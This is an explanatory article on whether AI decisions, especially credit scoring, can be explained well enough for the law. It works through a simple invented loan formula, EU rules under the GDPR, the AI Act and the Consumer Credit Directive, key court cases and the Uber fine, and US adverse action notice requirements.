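# Can AI decisions be explained well enough for the law, and is full transparency possible?

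## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and why does the law ask for one?

An explanation of an AI decision describes, in terms a person can follow, how a computer system used information about someone to reach a result that matters to them, such as a refused loan, a rejected job application or a stopped benefit. Laws in several places require such explanations. European Union law contains a number of these requirements. The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn down a credit application, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. The affected person is the person the system makes a decision about. The provider is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it on people, so a bank that buys a scoring model from a software firm is a deployer. Several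 European rights apply only to a solely automated decision, meaning one in which no human had a meaningful part.

### From data to a decision

Explaining a program's output used to be fairly easy. In *Explanation and justification*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield describes MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. People had written every rule in it, so explaining a recommendation meant finding the programmers' choices behind it and showing them to the doctor.

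A machine-learning model gets its rules from data instead. A lender collects records of past loans, each with facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. Each kind of fact that the model uses, such as income, is called a feature. In the simplest models, every feature has a weight, a number that determines how much it raises or lowers the result. The training program repeatedly compares the model's results with what borrowers did and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, so nobody enters the final values by hand. For a new applicant, the model then produces a score, which becomes a decision only once the deployer has set a threshold.

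An invented lender will serve as the running example. Its model is far simpler than most real ones:

score = −4 + 1.0 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 0.2 × years at address − 0.6 × open loans

The lender approves any application that scores 0 or above. One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has lived at the same address for 2 years and has 2 open loans. The score is −4 + 3.0 + 0.4 − 1.2 = −1.8, so the lender refuses. The lender would have approved the same applicant with a threshold of −2, so an explanation of the refusal that covers only the weights leaves out the threshold, which people chose.

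This model contains four numbers besides the threshold. Real models may contain billions, and they do more than add features up. The effect of income, for example, may depend on hundreds of other features.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained mostly to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then trained further on what a good answer looks like. A deployer who uses one to sort loan applications enters the application as text, perhaps preceded by the lender's policy, and gets back text that contains the decision. There is no short list of features behind that decision. It may have depended on a turn of phrase in the covering letter or the order of the documents. The same file can also get a different answer on a second run, because deployers often let the software pick each fragment partly at random. A language model can produce a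 paragraph of reasons on request, which the loan formula cannot do, but those reasons may not match the process that produced the decision.

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three things that keep people from understanding such systems: secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity that defeats even experts. If the lender keeps its formula secret because competitors might copy it or applicants might game it, a statute or a court order can force the lender to disclose it. If the lender publishes the formula but most applicants can't understand it, an adviser who can read formulas can help them. Neither remedy works for complexity. If the formula had four billion numbers instead of four, the lender could give them all to a team of engineers, who would still be unable to read off why this applicant failed.

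A neural network is a model built from many layers of simple connected units. Its raw weights mean nothing to a reader even in very basic cases, as Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas point out in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report on explainable AI (XAI) for CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation. So when a company says it cannot explain a decision, it is worth finding out which of the three obstacles it means, because a trade secret is not a scientific limit.

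Even a rule that anyone can read may not be a satisfying explanation. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can follow, from nonintuitive models, whose rules make no sense to the people who read them. Suppose a lending model had learned to give weight to the type of web browser an applicant used, an example that also appears in the CERRE report. Applicants could read the rule, but few would see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and a clearer description would not help them.

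### What counts as an explanation

A group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists around Harvard's Berkman Klein Center worked out what the law usually wants from an explanation. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, define it as a description, understandable to humans, of the process by which a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. To be useful it must let an observer tell how far a given input influenced the result, which comes down to answering at least one of three questions:

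- What were the main factors?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different ones alike?

The invented lender can answer them all. Income added 3.0 to the score, years at the address added 0.4, and the open loans subtracted 1.2. Paying off both loans would have raised the score to −0.6, which is still a refusal, so the loans counted against the applicant but did not decide the outcome on their own. A neighbour who has the same loans and the same 2 years at the address but earns 5,000 euros scores 0.2 and gets the money, entirely because of the higher income.

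Computer scientists call these answers about single decisions local explanations, and an account of the whole system a global explanation. For the loan formula, it is easy to get from the global explanation to a local one, because anyone who has the formula can work out any case. A complicated model may refuse one applicant because of payment history and the next because of income, and a general description of what the model weighs will not show which reason applied to whom. Even a thousand explanations of individual refusals may not show how the whole system works.

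An explanation in this sense doesn't have to reveal a system's inner workings. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that no court traces the signals in a human decision-maker's neurons, and they see no more need to trace the bits through a computer. One can instead vary the inputs and see how the output changes. They concluded that software could mostly supply the kind of explanation the law already requires of people, though sometimes at considerable expense. An after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate method applied once the model has produced its decision. The alternative is a readable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, as with the lender's formula.

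A complete causal account of a decision can still leave out what an applicant wants to know. Hadfield imagines a loan officer who lies in a brain scanner while deciding. The scan might correctly show that a certain brain region was instrumental in the refusal, but that would be neither a good nor a bad reason for it. Hadfield thinks the applicant wants a justification, which shows that the decision is right under the rules that govern such decisions. In most markets, "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is an acceptable justification, but "your loan officer lost your file at poker" is not. Miller (2017) makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where a justification gives grounds for thinking a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. The score of −1.8 fully explains the refusal but doesn't settle whether a lender should count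 years at an address at all. Selbst and Barocas argue that answering that question requires looking at how people developed the model as well as at the model itself.

Some scholars conclude that the legal debate focuses on the wrong thing. Gillis and Simons, writing on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), want the law to focus on justifying whole systems of decision-making rather than on giving technical explanations to isolated individuals. Their view has merit, but justifying a decision still depends on knowing what caused it. To show that it did not refuse a loan because of the applicant's race, a lender has to know why it did refuse. Hadfield allows for this, since she sets causal detail aside only where no rule depends on it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also notes a practical danger, which is that a decision-maker can offer a rational-looking basis for an unjustifiable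 decision precisely to discourage anyone from contesting it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect what produced the decision. Suppose a lender uses a formula with four numbers to refuse a loan, and its letter blames the applicant's recent change of job. This explanation is plausible because lenders do worry about job changes, but it is unfaithful if the formula doesn't take them into account. Anyone can catch the mismatch by checking a formula with four numbers, but nobody can catch it in a model with billions by reading the letter. Human judgement of how good an explanation seems doesn't test its faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

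An explanation can also help people without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words supposedly behind a model's answer, but actually marks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the tool than without it, even though every highlight would be false. In law, the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

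They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation shorter than the model loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and the sensible question is how faithful it is and for which cases. Researchers still use both the distinction and the idea that faithfulness comes in degrees, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) does.

Completeness conflicts with understanding in a similar way. Simplifying an account leaves out details, some of which may matter to some readers, and the CERRE report predicts that this trade-off will always exist. Full transparency would require an account that is at once complete, faithful and understandable to the person who receives it. The invented lender can give such an account in one line of arithmetic, which is the main way the example differs from real cases.

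### What the law wants explanations for

Explanations take time and money, and nobody demands them for everything. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found three conditions under which society tends to expect reasons from human decision-makers: the decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would do some good, and there is some reason to suspect one. These conditions hold only loosely. An American judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge a mistake, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. *Reason Giving without Reasoners* (2025), a piece on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, observes that a short description is enough in simple cases, such as when a camera has filmed a driver going through a red light. It finds more need for reasons when public bodies use complex statistical methods to hand out benefits and burdens,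 since citizens may then doubt that any chain of reasoning connects the facts to the outcome.

The condition about suspicion fits automated decisions badly, because an applicant who gets a bare refusal has no way of forming a suspicion that would justify asking for more. This is one reason for tying explanation to the right to contest. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) starts from the premise that the GDPR's safeguards for solely automated decisions cannot work unless the affected person can at least partly understand the decision.

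Explanations have uses besides contesting a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) say an explanation should help the affected person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would bring a better result next time. Regulators, judges and the deployer's own staff have further needs. When a loan is refused, understanding the decision, correcting data, challenging the refusal, exposing discrimination and court review all matter, and they require different information.

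Helping a person understand a decision requires the least explanation. A short, true statement is usually enough, such as "the applicant's income was too low for someone with two open loans."

To correct wrong data, the applicant needs to see the record and hardly needs the model. If a clerk typed 3,000 where the payslip had 5,000, the true score is 0.2 and the refusal was a mistake. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar case, in which a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant. They compare two remedies. The first is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, but may not mention the wrong figure. The second is to show the applicant the file and ask whether it is correct, which is easier and catches the error whenever the applicant can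 recognise it.

Contestability is the affected person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Recourse is the ability to get a better decision later by changing one's own circumstances. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the two by the person's attitude, since someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct and someone who contests it does not. Telling the applicant that 4,800 euros a month would have been enough gives useful recourse, but it doesn't help an applicant who thinks the lender misjudged the case. According to Huang and Grote, that applicant needs information that shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, though overturning the decision may take more.

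In discrimination cases, the two aims require different facts. Lenders and employers may not use facts such as race or sex, most of which people cannot easily change, but advice on recourse is useful only if it concerns things they can change. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual will serve both purposes. Some of the necessary facts are also outside the model. They discuss the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, which centred on employers' use of personality tests. Behm needed to know that a better test result would have won him an interview, but he also needed to show that his illness had lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work.

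Indirect discrimination is even harder to detect from one file. The invented formula doesn't include origin, but someone with this applicant's income and loans passes only after 11 years at one address, a requirement that nobody who arrived in the country three years ago can meet. Finding out whether the rule shuts out newcomers in practice requires data on thousands of applications and who the applicants were. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some discrimination shows up only in such aggregate data, and that testing for it means collecting the characteristics that the decision must not depend on.

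A court that reviews the refusal needs evidence as well as reasons. It has to know which legal standard applied, what the system did on the day, and who is responsible for it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats who approved the judgment and who supervises it as one of four kinds of explanation. The others are what influenced the outcome, why the standards are just, and how to get the outcome corrected or reviewed. Giving one kind does not supply the others. Some of the evidence may never have existed, because software keeps no record of its decisions unless somebody designs it to. For the invented lender, the court would want the weights and threshold in force on the date of the refusal, the data that went in, and the name of whoever signed off the model, though none of these would tell the applicant whether to pay off a loan.

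## What must be explained under European law?

European law provides partial rights to an explanation in three separate laws. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that software takes alone. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI systems, covers decisions that organisations take on the basis of certain systems, even when a person makes the final decision. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers most loans to consumers. Someone who wants to know why a lender refused them must first work out which law applies, because that determines who owes the explanation and what it must contain. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right at all.

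### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to do so to enter or carry out a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on the contract or on the person's agreement, it must at least let them obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't mention an explanation.

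Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to see their own data. The duty to provide it falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person who faces a solely automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to give the same information without a request. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, guide courts in interpreting it but create no duties of their own.

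In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR created no such right. An earlier draft from the European Parliament had put the explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it only in the recital, a change they took to be deliberate. They also pointed out that Articles 13 and 15 use the same words. A controller has to supply the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before any decision exists, so they concluded that "the logic involved" could only mean a general description of the system in both articles. On this reading, the invented lender would have to tell applicants that it scores income, years at an address and open loans, but would not have to tell any of them why they were refused.

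Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is "meaningful" if the person can do something with it, so it must at least let them use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated from explaining a decision, since a full enough description of the system already explains the individual case. That holds for the invented lender's formula, but much less for a language model.

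National courts didn't settle what must be explained. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled similarly. Such weights are a global explanation, so they may not show why a particular applicant failed.

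### SCHUFA and the question of who decided

When a bank buys credit scores from an agency, each can send a customer to the other for an explanation. SCHUFA, a German company, sells scores that predict how likely a person is to do something such as repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the individual elements and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

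The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw a gap in this arrangement. If only the bank takes a decision, the agency owes no information about the logic. The bank owes that information but cannot supply it, because it received only the score. The court therefore asked whether producing the score could count as the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) answered that it could. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated it automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low, which met the condition on effects. So where a lender "draws strongly"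 on an agency's score, the agency has taken a solely automated decision. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so such an agency needs one of the three exceptions.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, noted that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding about how banks used the score to decide whether a score was a decision at all. The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly". A lender whose staff regularly overrule the score can fairly argue that the agency did not make the decision.

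An Austrian case from 2025 was much clearer. A consumer applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it about a minute later. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved. The supplier had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870 as a decisive criterion. The authority applied Article 22 to the agency and prohibited it from calculating and passing on this consumer's scores for automated decisions without their consent.

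### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

SCHUFA established who must provide the information, but not what it must contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her finances as too weak. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court and pleaded trade secrecy. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h). The agency had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had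 reached her score.

She had won, but the agency sent her nothing more. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the agency still owed her. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
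- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The Vienna court wanted CK to be able to check the agency's explanation because it seemed to be false. The information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but according to the assessment that reached the phone company, she was unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court worried that the right of access would be useless if any controller could satisfy it with incorrect information.

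The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", which the GDPR's language versions render differently. The Dutch text suggests useful information and the Romanian relevant information, while the English and German words can refer either to how easy the information is to understand or to how valuable it is. The Court decided that all these meanings apply together. It then reasoned that, when a decision is solely automated, the main purpose of the information is to let the person state a view and contest the result, which nobody can do without understanding the reasons. With support from recital 71, the Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it gave for the person.

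That settles the 2017 debate, at least for solely automated decisions, largely in favour of Selbst and Powles. It also largely rules out the Amsterdam approach, because aggregate weights don't explain a result.

The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and easily understandable form. A complex formula, an algorithm or a detailed account of every step does not meet this requirement, because none of these is a concise and intelligible explanation. Much of what the expert had listed was therefore unsuitable as an explanation for CK herself. The complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and "how they have been used" (Court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

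The Court said, as an example, that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could write, "We looked at your income, your time at your address and your open loans. With the same loans and address, we would have approved you at 4,800 euros a month." The Court left it to the national judge to decide whether such a statement is enough in a given case, so lenders cannot assume it will always be accepted. The Court treated the accuracy of the data separately. Checking for a wrong figure falls under the general right to a copy of one's data, so the applicant can ask for the file as well as the explanation. Making both requests avoids the problem that Huang and Grote found in relying on a counterfactual alone.

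The Court thus requires an explanation that faithfully describes what the controller actually did and that the affected person can understand. The explanation need not be complete, so the GDPR demands less than full transparency. But the rule still depends on somebody being able to produce a short and faithful account of any system that makes decisions alone. The Court doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, but that doesn't guarantee that such an account can be produced for models with billions of numbers.

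Faithfulness is also the requirement that CK could do least to enforce. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check that the decision rested on the reasons given. The Court of Justice did not grant her the expert's list for that purpose, but it held that she could see the credit profile the agency had actually sent to the phone company, and that the agency had to explain why that profile's result differed from the one it had reported to her. This helps someone who has already noticed a contradiction, but an applicant who receives a false explanation that happens to fit the outcome has nothing to compare it with.

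Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a controller that believes an answer would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the affected person may see. This balancing may limit the answer, but it should not end in a refusal to provide any information. An Austrian statute had excluded access as a general rule wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because a member state cannot fix the outcome of the balancing in advance. Secrecy, one of Burrell's three sources of opacity, therefore no longer gives a controller a complete defence. However, the procedure takes time and depends on an authority or judge able to understand what the controller hands over.

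### The Uber fine

Both judgments came about because individuals kept litigating over a loan or a phone contract. A regulator can act against a whole practice, as the Dutch data protection authority did in August 2026 when it fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions about its drivers.

The case began in 2020 with a collective complaint in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, represented more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. Uber's software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and it blocked drivers with low customer ratings temporarily or, in some cases, permanently. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened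 in these decisions and that their effect was significant because drivers with blocked accounts cannot earn money from rides. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* reports that the authority also concluded that Uber had failed to tell drivers properly when automated systems made such decisions.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the conduct to 2018–2022, whereas The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* dates the incidents to 2020–2022. PPC Land gives 21 August 2026 as the decision's publication date. Uber has announced an appeal, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*.

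Uber considers the penalty disproportionate. It told reporters that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, and that it no longer removes anyone permanently through automated systems alone. That figure excludes other years and fraud suspensions, and The Next Web notes that the authority has published no total. Even so, the case shows that Article 22 requires more than an explanation. A clear letter to each driver would have met the complaint about information, but it would not have let a driver wrongly flagged by the software reach a human.

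### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation is certain only when no human had a meaningful part in the decision. A company can avoid Article 22 by giving a person real power over the decision, and it may then have no duty to explain the software's logic. Article 86 of the AI Act addresses decisions that involve both software and a person.

The right belongs to any affected person about whom a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. It covers the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes employment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. Article 86 excludes one entry on the list, systems that help run critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously,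 in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This last condition depends on the person's own view, so it is easier to meet than a requirement to prove actual harm.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the deployer must, on request, give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose a loan officer at the invented lender sees the score of −1.8, reads the rest of the file and refuses the loan. The lender would have to tell the applicant that the officer had used a score, how much it counted and the main grounds for the refusal. Article 86 doesn't explicitly require the lender to explain how the model arrived at −1.8. If the score was the main reason for refusing, a court might regard the reasons for the score as a main element of the decision, but the wording doesn't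 settle this. The AI Act therefore requires less explanation of the model than the GDPR does, but more of the procedure in which it was used.

Article 86 does not apply where EU law, or national law in compliance with EU law, provides an exception or restriction for the use of certain systems. Under Article 86(3), it also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR arguably provides that right for solely automated decisions, which would leave Article 86 to cover mostly decisions that a human makes with the help of an AI system.

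A deployer that bought its system can explain only what it knows about it, and the Wiesbaden court noticed this gap in knowledge between SCHUFA and the banks. Article 13 of the AI Act addresses the gap by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, what the system can do to help explain its output. As Górski notes, Article 13 and the human oversight duty in Article 14 govern the relationship between provider and deployer and give consumers no direct rights. Article 13 still affects what consumers learn, because a lender's letter to an applicant will seldom contain more about the model than the provider passed on.

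### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council therefore passed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

The regulation did not postpone or amend Article 86 itself. It defers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and its amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation has formally existed since then.

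Anyone who tries to use Article 86 now will probably fail, because it applies only to high-risk AI systems, and the amendment deferred the rules that make a system high-risk, which are in Section 1 of Chapter III. An affected person could argue that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, but the amended Article 111 makes that argument hard to sustain. It says that if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the Chapter III date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly from that date on. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must in any case comply by 2 August 2030.

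The effect could last well beyond 2027. A private lender that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes the system's design may never owe an explanation under Article 86, while a competitor that installs the same software in January 2028 would owe one from the start. The amendment did postpone the provider's duty under Article 13 to give deployers the information, because that article is in Section 2 of Chapter III.

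In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate bill from the same package. The bill would turn the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. An organisation could then treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The July 2026 regulation leaves Article 22 unchanged and amends only the AI Act and two product-safety laws, on aviation and machinery.

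### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, member states have had to apply a separate rule for borrowers, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023). A directive takes effect through national laws, so an applicant will normally rely on their own country's version. The directive covers consumer credit of up to 100,000 euros, including loans under 200 euros and "buy now, pay later" schemes. It excludes mortgages and loans for buying property. It also excludes ordinary contracts for continuing services that the customer pays for in instalments, so a case like CK's phone contract would still fall under the GDPR.

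Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then obtain human intervention from the creditor, as the European Parliament notes in its summary of the directive. This includes the right to receive an explanation, to state a point of view and to ask the creditor to review the assessment and the decision. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing as well as its significance and effects on the decision.

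Górski finds the content of this right vague. He says that anything from a bare notice that the bank had used an AI system to a set of equations could satisfy the word "logic". The GDPR uses similar wording, so he treats it as an important guide to the directive. If courts agree, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* will supply much of the missing detail, and sending the consumer an algorithm will not count as an explanation. Górski also wants the explanation to include a legal justification of the refusal, which is more than the Court of Justice has required.

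### Three triggers compared

The three laws ask different things of the machine before they give anyone a right to an explanation.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part played by the software | Takes the decision alone, or produces a score on which another organisation draws strongly | Produces output on the basis of which the deployer decides | Processes personal data somewhere in the credit assessment |
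| Who must explain | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The deployer | The creditor |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing |
| Field | Any | Annex III uses, except critical infrastructure | Consumer credit up to 100,000 euros, with no mortgages |
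| Start | May 2018 | August 2026, but probably of no use before December 2027 | November 2026 |

If the invented lender's software sends out the refusal by itself, all three triggers are met. Suppose instead that a loan officer looks at the score, interviews the applicant, often departs from the score and in this case refuses. The GDPR's trigger is hard to meet because the officer played a real part in the decision. Article 86's "on the basis of" still fits if the score was among the officer's grounds, and the directive's "involves" fits easily. In a third version, the software only adds up the applicant's bank transactions to estimate monthly spending, and the officer does everything else by hand. The directive still applies because this is automated processing within a credit assessment, but Article 86 would be harder to apply.

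The directive is therefore the easiest of the three for a borrower to use, and Górski contrasts its low threshold with the long argument over "solely" in the GDPR. He concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because Article 86(3) limits it to cases where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, and the directive does.

Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, draws the line less sharply and holds that the GDPR and the AI Act need to complement the directive's rule. This is plainly right for the GDPR, which the directive's recitals leave untouched. For the AI Act, the answer depends on the words "only to the extent" in Article 86(3), which suggest comparing the two rights in each case rather than excluding a whole sector. Górski's reading is persuasive for an ordinary consumer loan, where the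 directive already gives the borrower an explanation of the assessment and of its effects on the decision. It doesn't carry over to a mortgage or to a loan for a self-employed person's business, because the directive covers neither. If a bank employee makes a real decision on such an application with the help of a score, Article 86 may be the only one of the three rights that the applicant can use. That right will be available from December 2027 at the earliest, and only if the bank's system is new enough.

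## What must be explained in the United States and elsewhere?

American lenders have had to explain refusals for about fifty years, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to give refused applicants a right to reasons. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the detailed rules, called *Regulation B*, and publishes an official commentary interpreting them.

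### The adverse action notice

A lender that refuses credit, or takes certain other steps against a borrower, must send an adverse action notice. For a new application, the notice is due within 30 days after the lender has all the information it normally considers. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to cite the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score as the reason.

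The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* also requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even when the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The bureau's example is the age of the applicant's car. A lender whose model relies on such a factor may not substitute a reason that sounds more sensible. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from what the officer actually reviewed. If software screens applications and an officer then judges those that pass, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

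In a scoring system, every factor adds to or subtracts from the total, so the lender needs a way to pick out the principal reasons. The commentary describes two methods and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. Both methods compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

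Suppose the invented lender compares the refused applicant with applicants who only just passed, who average 3.8 points for income, 0.8 for years at their address and −0.6 for open loans. The refused applicant had 3.0, 0.4 and −1.2. The shortfalls are 0.8 for income, 0.6 for loans and 0.4 for the address, which add up to the 1.8 points by which the applicant missed the threshold. The notice would list income first, then open loans, then length of residence. If the lender used the average of all applicants instead, the order could be different, so two lawful notices about the same refusal may give different main reasons.

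The notice can be very short. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB also thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Congress seems to have had more detail in mind. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, according to which applicants would benefit from learning of "their short residence in the area" or "their recent change of employment". The Court of Justice of the European Union also requires more, since it wants people to understand how a system used their data. The American applicant would learn that income mattered but not that 4,800 euros a month would have been enough.

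When a lender uses a credit score, a second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused for other reasons, so the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the reasons ECOA requires. A borrower who finds a mistake in a credit report can dispute it with the credit bureau.

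The American rule has some practical advantages over the European ones. Applicants do not have to work out how much of the decision a machine made, and they can sue a lender that breaks the rule for their losses and up to 10,000 dollars in punitive damages. But ECOA gives them no right to have a human reconsider the application. An applicant who gets accurate reasons but thinks they are foolish has to find another lender, unless the reasons point to discrimination or a factual error.

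### The withdrawn circular

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for refusing credit. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

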